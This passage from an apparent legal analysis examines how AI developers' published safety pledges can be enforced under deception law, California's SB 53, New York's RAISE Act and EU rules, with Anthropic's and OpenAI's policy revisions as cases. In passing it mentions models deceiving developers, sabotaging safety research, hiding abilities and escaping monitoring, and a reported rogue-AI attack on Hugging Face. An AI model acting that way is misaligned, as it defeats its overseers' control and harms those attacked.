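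A second exemption from California's anti-SLAPP law covers some suits brought solely in the public interest, which might help charities that ask for a court order and no money. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 can also argue that the law doesn't reach their claims, because they use executives' warnings only as evidence. In *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that the law applies only when speech is itself the alleged wrong, so using speech as evidence of a wrong is not enough.

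The law exempts enforcement actions by the attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys acting as public prosecutors. It is meant to stop private parties from using the cost of a lawsuit to silence opponents, whereas prosecutors are supposed to act for the public and answer to voters or other officials. An early motion could also delay action against a continuing fraud. OpenAI therefore can't use such a motion against California's suit, but it can still raise a First Amendment defense.

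Breyer drew a similar distinction between private and public enforcement in *Nike*. He worried about private claimants who had suffered no harm and wanted to continue a political argument in court, without the practical limits that tend to keep public agencies focused on economic harm. *Private Attorneys General and The First Amendment* describes this as a constitutional challenge to private enforcement, separate from older complaints that such claimants behave like extortionists. The distinction assumes that prosecutors are less partisan than activists, which is not always true of elected attorneys general.

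### Does judging accuracy mean judging viewpoint?

The FTC's proposed policy on accuracy raises a bigger constitutional problem because it covers chatbots' answers as well as what companies say about the chatbots. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the agency can't apply an accuracy standard without deciding which answers are right. They compare the policy to a rule requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices, or carry a warning, if an agency decides they have put ideology before truth. They also point out that the FTC's examples, such as a developer pursuing "equity", come from one side of a political dispute. A later Commission could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines.

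Sayyed also criticizes the proposal's exemptions. The FTC would not object to certain safety refusals or to limits imposed for cybersecurity, although these also steer a model away from what the user asked for. He argues that a neutral rule would treat all undisclosed objectives alike, and that exempting some invites suspicion that the agency is policing opinions.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the main precedent, the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, and that the government can't rebalance those choices. ICLE argues that developers make similar editorial choices when they select training data and set rules for a model's answers. Sayyed is more cautious because *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in that case whether a person is still making an expressive choice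 when a language model decides what to remove.

The proposal's option of disclosing a model's objectives raises another problem. The government can require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the data used to train a model. Public Knowledge and its partners say the proposal would instead make a company announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid this problem by asking only for a factual description of what the system does.

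A defender of the proposal can reply that it is about broken promises. Mint, citing Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately steering its chatbot towards liberal views. If the promise was express and the training instructions showed the steering, the FTC could prove that the company broke its promise without deciding whether liberal views are correct. The reply is much less convincing for an implied promise to give the "best output", because the FTC would have to decide which answer was best.

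Enforcing a factual safety claim avoids most of these problems. An investigator can check Anthropic's claim about two-party controls without considering the models' output. Similarly, the government can punish a newspaper for lying to advertisers about its circulation, even though it can't punish the paper for its politics. Like the civil liberties groups, ICLE and Sayyed accept that deception law can apply to false claims about AI products.

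A developer could answer that judging some safety claims also requires a regulator to take sides. Experts disagree about what makes a model "safe" or a test "adequate", so a case about those words could become a dispute over scientific opinion, unlike a case about whether a named test took place.

Even a well-founded case could violate the First Amendment if an agency brought it to punish a company for its opinions. Public Knowledge and its partners cite Supreme Court cases to argue that a motive to suppress speech can make government action unconstitutional. Anthropic, which has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, might raise this defence against the FTC, but it would need evidence that the agency acted because of the company's views.

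## Can a company escape liability by changing, qualifying or withdrawing a pledge?

A developer worried about its safety pledges can rewrite, qualify or withdraw them before anyone sues, rather than wait to raise a First Amendment defense in court. The law usually allows this if the company does it openly, but a new policy doesn't make an earlier false statement true.

### Changing the terms after customers have relied on them

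The main precedent is the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004). Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" children's reading course online, told parents it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information without their explicit consent. According to the complaint, the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories in April 2003, along with the age range and sex of their children. On 20 June it posted a new privacy policy that allowed the sharing, but it did nothing to alert customers to the change.

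The FTC made three claims:

- Renting the information contradicted the old policy, which was ordinary deception.
- Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes and had not done so, which was also deception.
- Applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair.

The unfairness claim was new. The FTC announced the case as its first over a material change to a privacy policy. The injury was modest, mainly unwanted post and telemarketing calls according to the FTC (2004), and Gateway had earned only about $4,600. But parents could not avoid the injury, because they had already handed over the information.

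Under the FTC (2004) order, Gateway may not share information it collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer opts in. A company can therefore adopt a weaker policy for new customers by telling them about it, but it needs consent before applying that policy to information from earlier customers. Gateway settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory.

The FTC repeated the claim against Facebook in 2011 and against 1Health, a genetic testing company, in 2023. It extended the warning to AI developers on 13 February 2024 in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). The post warned that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on customers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024). According to Security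 Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the post cited Gateway as a precedent.

### Does the same rule protect people from a weaker safety policy?

Customers don't usually give anything in return for a safety policy. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot in March and learns in April that the developer has relaxed its testing can cancel, so the FTC would struggle to show that the injury was unavoidable. Anthropic (2023) also wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the commitments mainly concerned future models and did not alter its present products, so a customer would find it hard to argue that those commitments were part of what they had bought.

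Some customers can't leave so easily. Suppose a hospital spends a year building its records system around a particular model, partly because the developer promised certain safeguards against data theft. If the developer then removes those safeguards from that model, the hospital is in nearly the same position as the parents in the Gateway case. The hospital would have a much weaker complaint if the developer relaxed its rules only for models it had not yet built.

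Gateway's broken promise to give notice is a closer match for Anthropic's promises about policy changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to note any update in its policy before implementing it. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to publishing each new version by the date it takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog. If Anthropic secretly relaxed a rule, it would break that commitment, even though it is free to relax the same rule publicly.

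A company can announce a change and still make it at a convenient time. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The standard no longer required protection against employees with ongoing access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so it avoided the notice problem in Gateway. But a reader who knew only the older standard would have misunderstood a statement that said only that the model met ASL-3.

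### When disclaimers fail

A statement of intention such as "we intend to" protects a company mainly when the company had a real plan and later failed to carry it out.

A disclaimer works if it changes what readers understand. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed small cheques, usually for $3.50, to individuals and businesses. Under the fine print, anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for monthly internet service, and about 225,000 recipients cashed them. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was accurate, because the cheque looked like a refund or rebate.

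The same court has distinguished between clear and ambiguous headlines in cases about packaging. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the front of a box of children's snacks showed fruits that the snacks did not contain. The court held that parents did not have to check the ingredient list on the side. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the court found the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle ambiguous and let the company rely on the back label to explain them.

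A developer that calls its model "aligned" might therefore be able to rely on a definition elsewhere in its policy, although the FTC could take Ferguson's stricter view of undefined words. But if it writes "We test every model before release", it should not expect an exception on page 13 to protect it from liability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A footnote near the end, on page 13, which is no longer in the policy, allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent protections. An ordinary customer who read only the opening would have missed this exception. A large business customer or a professional investor might be expected to read the whole document, so the footnote would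 probably help Anthropic more in a securities case, where specific warnings can also bring a forecast within the safe harbour.

A reserved right to amend a pledge protects a company only for conduct after the amendment. If a developer promises to test its models, releases an untested one on Tuesday and deletes the promise on Friday, it still broke the promise. Gateway's old policy also mentioned future changes, but that did not protect the company.

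### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the clearest example of a developer withdrawing a major safety pledge. In 2023 the company wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the required safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

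The first version of Anthropic's rules had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments. It wrote in a footnote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

By February 2026 the behaviour of rivals had become central to the policy.

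| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic would pause or delay** | Whenever it lacked the safeguards its models required | If a model in training needed stronger security than Anthropic had | For highly capable models, if it had a significant lead or if all relevant competitors had strong safety measures |
| **Effect of rivals' conduct** | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them | Decides whether the commitment to delay applies |
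| **Status of the strictest safeguards** | Commitments | Commitments, subject to the footnote | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |

Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model partly by whether it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as long as necessary, but only while it believes it still has the lead.

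Anthropic softened the retreat slightly in April 2026, when version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company might consider pausing in other circumstances too, according to the policy's changelog. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. That pledge would be extremely hard to enforce, since Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it.

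Version 3.0 does contain other firm commitments. Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports, to keep its safeguards in line with those reports or disclose the differences, and to have an outside reviewer check its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year. These promises are easier to check than the old promise to pause, which depended on Anthropic's own judgement of how capable its models were. The new policy therefore leaves the company less exposed to liability for failing to pause, but commits it to regularly making factual statements that investigators could test.

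#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had found the capability thresholds ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies did not settle whether the models were dangerous. Second, the American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

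Anthropic also argued in the policy that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The company could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to comply with, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That point deserves some weight, because outsiders would have been less likely to notice weaker definitions.

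#### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead release models when it was satisfied with its own arguments. He still thought that openly withdrawing the commitments showed more integrity than silently breaching them later.

Other critics objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider defending the change in a personal capacity replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But the insider accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had firmly promised to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

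The defence fits the 2025 footnote better than it fits the first version, whose emergency clause was much narrower. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic gave a similar impression in public in 2023, when it announced that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. It gave the British government the same description in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

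### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had adopted a similar provision earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

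OpenAI's clause is somewhat easier to enforce because it starts from a safeguard and permits an exception, while Anthropic's version 3.0 makes its commitment to delay depend on the competition from the outset. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard without announcing it, a regulator could point to a broken condition. Under Anthropic's text, a regulator would first have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead or strong evidence about its competitors' safety, and the company may reasonably dispute either.

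Both clauses also weaken any claim that the company promised to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did. But they do not protect a company that lowers a safeguard while telling customers it is still in place.

### Would an announced withdrawal break the law?

Under the FTC Act, Anthropic's announcement alone was almost certainly not deceptive. Anthropic told readers that the policy had changed, and anyone who subscribed afterwards could read the new terms. The FTC would need evidence of other conduct, such as Anthropic failing to follow the old policy while it was in force. The FTC would also have a case if Anthropic had decided in, say, November 2025 to abandon the promise to pause but kept advertising it until February.

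Old descriptions of a policy can also create legal risk. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, that when models reached certain thresholds "we will implement additional safeguards". Anthropic was still using that wording in July 2026. The sentence is defensible, because version 3.0 of the policy lists safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do. But a reader might take it to cover the stricter safeguards that Anthropic now says it can't promise to adopt alone.

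State consumer laws would mostly lead to the same result. California could argue under the unfair prong of its law that abandoning a safety commitment harms the public, even if the company announces the change. The company would answer that the law never required it to make the commitment, and a judge would probably be reluctant to turn a voluntary policy into a permanent duty. A statute that requires developers to publish and follow a policy could change that result.

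People who bought shares in November 2026 would have a weak securities claim based on the new policy, because Anthropic had replaced the old one nine months earlier. Private investors who bought before February 2026 would have to show that the old promise was misleading at the time.

Changing a pledge silently would be riskier than announcing the change. Some courts recognise a duty to update a statement that later events have made misleading. In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997), the food company had told investors that it aimed to keep its debt below roughly 70% of its capital. It did not revise that guideline when it negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a deal that would push the figure to about 80%. A federal appeals court let investors sue. Another appeals court has rejected the duty to update. Where the duty exists, an accurate announcement usually satisfies it.

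Leniency towards announced changes is useful because, if withdrawing a policy automatically broke the law, a developer might leave up a policy it no longer followed, or never publish one.

### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

Critics of enforcing safety pledges often object that lawyers will tell companies to stop making them. The JBS settlement supports this objection, since New York itself required the meat company to call net zero a goal rather than a commitment.

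Evidence from climate pledges is mixed. In 2022 South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 12 countries and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based emissions targets beyond the minimum. The survey measured companies' plans, not the effect of a change in the law, and South Pole sells advice on the subject.

In June 2024, Canada required companies to support certain environmental claims with evidence based on recognised methods, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website, saying the law created uncertainty. The incident doesn't show whether the group deleted truthful information or claims it could not support.

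Among large companies, though, climate pledges multiplied while the legal risk grew. Net Zero Tracker, which follows the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, counted 417 with net-zero targets in December 2020 and 929 in June 2023. Over roughly the same period, lawsuits about misleading climate claims became much more common. The Grantham Research Institute in London counted 47 new ones in 2023. Pledges might have grown even faster without the lawsuits.

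Privacy policies also became more common after enforcement began. In early 1998, months before the GeoCities case, the FTC reviewed more than 1,400 websites and found that only about 14% of commercial sites said anything about how they used personal information. In 2000 it found at least one privacy statement on 88% of a random sample of busy commercial sites. Enforcement did not prevent this increase, though it did not necessarily cause it, because the two samples differed and companies were also trying to head off new legislation.

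Companies had learned to publish privacy policies, but many of the policies gave readers little information. Only 20% of the sites in the 2000 sample even partly met all four of the FTC's basic privacy standards on notice, choice, access and security. A 2021 study led by Ryan Amos examined more than a million privacy policies from about 130,000 websites. It found that the policies had doubled in length over two decades and become harder to read, and that they often failed to mention common tracking technologies.

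Investors' lawsuits may do more to discourage companies from making public statements. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies named in 827 securities class actions filed between 1996 and 2005, and found that they tended to disclose less after being sued. This may be partly because companies in legal trouble have less good news to share, and the study provides little evidence about competitors that weren't sued.

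Vagueness from AI developers is probably a bigger danger than silence. Because vague statements usually count as puffery, a cautious lawyer would prefer "We take security seriously" to a precise description of the company's access controls, even if the description is true. The public would lose useful information, including details that let outsiders judge which developers are careful.

Companies also face pressure to make specific statements. A bank that wants to know who can access a model may not buy it if the company offers only a slogan, and investors ask about risks that could stop a product's release. Statutes can also require a policy. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, Martin Degeling and colleagues found that the share of popular European websites with a privacy policy had risen from about 80% to 85%. But customers and investors mostly ask about risks to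 themselves, so they may do little to preserve a promise to protect other people from a biological weapon.

Companies also promise less for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it cited uncertain science, politics and competition, and no one appears to have sued it over the promise before then.

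## Which laws make breaking a published safety policy an offence in itself?

A statute can require a company to publish a safety policy and then penalise it for not following that policy. American food law similarly requires most food factories to write a plan for controlling hazards such as bacteria, and a factory that ignores its plan breaks the law even if no shopper has read it. California has applied the same idea to AI developers since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027.

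This removes several obstacles to enforcement under deception law. If a developer's policy says it will test each model for its ability to help build biological weapons, skipping the test is itself a violation. The state does not have to show that the policy misled a customer or influenced a purchase. The violation is civil, so it leads to a financial penalty, not a criminal conviction.

### Who must publish a framework in California?

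Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The lawyer Glassman explains in *California's SB 53* that the act applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to build and refine. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would not have those duties, no matter how dangerous its model was.

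*California SB 53* (2025) is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself.

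Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies in response
- its use of outside assessors
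- the protection of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using models inside the company, including models that get round its oversight

The law lists the topics a safety policy must cover but sets hardly any standards for them. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify how many it must use or what they must examine.

Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and any role outside evaluators played. A system card is enough if it contains this information. California has therefore made much of what seven companies promised the White House in 2023 a legal duty for the largest developers. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

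### The ban on false statements and its good-faith exception

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

Neither ban is limited to advertising, so both could apply to a chief executive's interview or essay. That makes them broader than consumer law, but also more open to a First Amendment challenge when the statement is part of a public debate.

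A company has a defence only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believed that a test had taken place but never asked anyone, the statement might not count as reasonable. The FTC's deception test has no such defence, so SB 53 is more lenient towards developers in this respect than the older law.

The exception covers only statements. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test before every release, and a manager approves a model in the honest but mistaken belief that the test is complete. The developer's announcement that it followed the framework might be protected, but the missed test would still be a violation. The manager's honesty could affect the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

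### Can a company change its framework first?

A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not set a standard for the quality of the justification.

Because of the 30 days, a company might relax a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later. It would argue that it had complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The state could answer that the company must follow its published framework, which remains the old one until the new version appears. The state's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but no court appears to have ruled on the point. Even on the company's reading, it could not tell anyone on Wednesday that it was still following the old rule.

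### Who enforces SB 53?

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 makes it a violation for an AI company to break its own published safety framework. The section also covers failing to publish required documents, failing to report serious incidents and making banned statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

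Without audits, Attorney General Bonta needs another way to find out what happens inside a laboratory. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and the state can issue subpoenas. In late 2025 Bonta also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

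### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

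OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had written this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, to clarify framework wording it called ambiguous. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. But it also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

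The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Under SB 53, the dispute would depend on the framework's text, not on what customers thought. If the text required the safeguards for every model at the high level, OpenAI could not excuse leaving them out by pointing to a sentence in a later safety report, unless that sentence counted as a properly published and justified change to the framework. If OpenAI's reading of the text was reasonable, the state would have a difficult case. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they may hesitate to read a framework that way when the result is a penalty. OpenAI's statement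 that it complied would have more protection than the model's release, because the good-faith exception covers statements.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has since announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026, Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models, and his office had opened a formal inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

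### Does California's suit against OpenAI use SB 53?

The title page of the complaint that California Attorney General Bonta filed in November cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is the maximum under the UCL, and SB 53's maximum is much higher. So the state does not appear to be seeking penalties under SB 53, although it could still rely on SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the UCL.

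The gaps in SB 53 may help explain the choice. The law didn't cover the July attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. An attack that stole data and hurt nobody doesn't fit well into the four kinds of incident that developers must report. Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, as listed by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour.

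SB 53 separately requires large developers to follow their frameworks, which must cover models that get round oversight inside the company. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring in its framework and did not provide it, that failure could violate SB 53 even if the attack that followed was not a reportable incident.

If California does borrow SB 53 for a UCL claim, it can try to prove that the company broke its framework without showing that anyone was likely to be deceived, and it can seek the court orders the UCL allows. A ruling would also provide the first guidance on what "comply with" means. If the state relies only on misleading statements, unfair practices and nuisance, it could win the whole case without testing SB 53.

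Borrowing might also let people other than the attorney general sue over violations of SB 53. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group use the UCL against a supermarket accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although the group could not have enforced the underlying laws directly. A city attorney, or a customer who had lost money, might try the same with SB 53. The developer would answer that the legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general alone. The text restricts only who may recover the law's own penalty, so it does not settle the question.

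### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

The New York legislature passed a tougher bill than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's own policy allowed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, September 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened California's law. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, the RAISE Act, after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with text modelled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk.

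New York kept some features of its own. Developers there have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers, will oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which California dropped. An audit could uncover a skipped test that no employee reports and no regulator suspects. Its usefulness would depend on what the auditor may see and whether the findings reach someone who can act on them. As with PricewaterhouseCoopers' reviews of Facebook, the standard the auditor applies also matters. An auditor who checks a developer only against the developer's own framework could give full marks to a company with a very lax one.

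The European Union has an older rule about voluntary codes, which the table sets beside the California and New York statutes.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, Article 6(2)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since December 2007 |
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same | Any business selling to consumers |
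| **What it must follow** | Its own published framework | Its own published framework | A code of conduct it says it is bound by |
| **Must the breach affect a consumer's decision?** | No | No | Yes, or be likely to |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with oversight by the new office | National authorities and courts, with consumer groups or competitors able to sue in some countries |
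| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Varies by country |

### The European rule on codes of conduct

Article 6(2)(b) is part of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It treats breaking a voluntary code as misleading if four conditions are met:

1. The company has undertaken to be bound by a code of conduct.
2. It has broken a commitment in the code that is firm and capable of being verified, not aspirational.
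3. It has indicated in its dealings with consumers that it is bound by the code.
4. The breach causes, or is likely to cause, the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

Because of the fourth condition, breaking a code is not an offence in itself in Europe. The rule still helps enforcers because it establishes in advance that a voluntary commitment can count, and it gives judges a test for separating commitments from aspirations. American judges have had to draw that distinction case by case, under the name of puffery.

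Suppose a developer tells French subscribers on its sign-up page that it is bound by the Seoul commitments of 2024, but never publishes the safety framework they call for. The commitments are probably a code of conduct, since the directive's definition includes rules that businesses agree to follow without any law imposing them. The developer can't use the fact that they are voluntary as a defence. The promise to publish a framework is firm, and anyone can check whether the developer has kept it. The statement on the sign-up page meets the third condition, which a speech at the summit might not.

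The case could still fail on the fourth condition, which would require the French authorities to show that an average subscriber might have chosen differently if they had known the framework was missing. This is the problem of materiality again. A hospital or a bank could not rely on the rule, because the directive protects only people buying for private purposes.

Some other Seoul promises would fail earlier. A promise not to release a model above an intolerable level of risk can hardly be verified until the company publishes a clear threshold. A company's own policy may also not be a "code", because the directive seems to use the term for rules that several businesses share. Authorities could then use the directive's general ban on misleading consumers, which expressly covers the extent of a trader's commitments.

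European law has become much stricter about advertising future environmental goals, but nothing comparable applies to promises about AI safety. Since September 2026, a company that advertises such a goal needs a detailed and realistic plan, with measurable targets, that an independent expert regularly checks. JBS's advertisement about net-zero bacon would have had trouble meeting that standard.

### What the company still decides

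Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than a "voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. A developer with a vague framework has less to violate than one with a precise framework. If two companies skip the same biological test, only the one that promised to run it has broken the duty to comply.

A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic, for example, complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California could argue that the scaling policy is also a framework, since the statute defines a framework by its function rather than its title. Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has published one.

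Either way, if Anthropic falsely said that it had carried out a safeguard in its voluntary scaling policy, SB 53's ban on false statements would apply, because the statement would concern how the company manages catastrophic risk. Failing to carry out the safeguard would not by itself violate that ban.

The ban might also make companies less frank. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, argued that it gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This danger is smaller than under ordinary deception law, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and a report with each new model. But they can still keep those documents short and avoid volunteering more in interviews.

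In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for California to pass a stronger law than SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

### Could Washington override these laws?

By mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI statutes, though the comprehensive AI bill was still pending. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

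A federal AI statute would be more likely to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act than general consumer law, because they were written specifically for frontier developers. Congress could make the duty to publish and follow a framework national, or remove it and leave the frameworks voluntary again.

The administration has also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with trade between states. That argument has been harder to make since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold there even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested that it might use its own powers to override state AI laws, and Bonta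 and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). An agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and the Commission's authority to regulate communications does not cover the training of AI models.

In certain circumstances, a developer can satisfy the duty to report incidents under California's SB 53 by following federal reporting requirements, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. The statute has no similar provision for a developer's duty to follow its published safety framework.

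If a court or Congress struck down that duty, the frameworks already on companies' websites would still be public statements. A developer that left its framework up but ignored it could face an ordinary deception case, in which the state would again have to show that the framework mattered to consumers.

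## What could a court or agency order an AI developer to do?

California can seek up to $1 million for each breach of a framework SB 53 requires. Under the older deception laws, a developer might pay nothing or billions of dollars, depending on who sues and how a judge counts the violations. A court can also order a company to change how it works, but the order must have some relation to what the company did wrong.

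### Why a first FTC case may bring no money

For decades the FTC asked federal judges to make deceptive companies repay their customers, relying on a section of the FTC Act that lets courts issue a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday lending companies had misled borrowers about what their loans would cost, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the power to issue an injunction did not include the power to order repayment.

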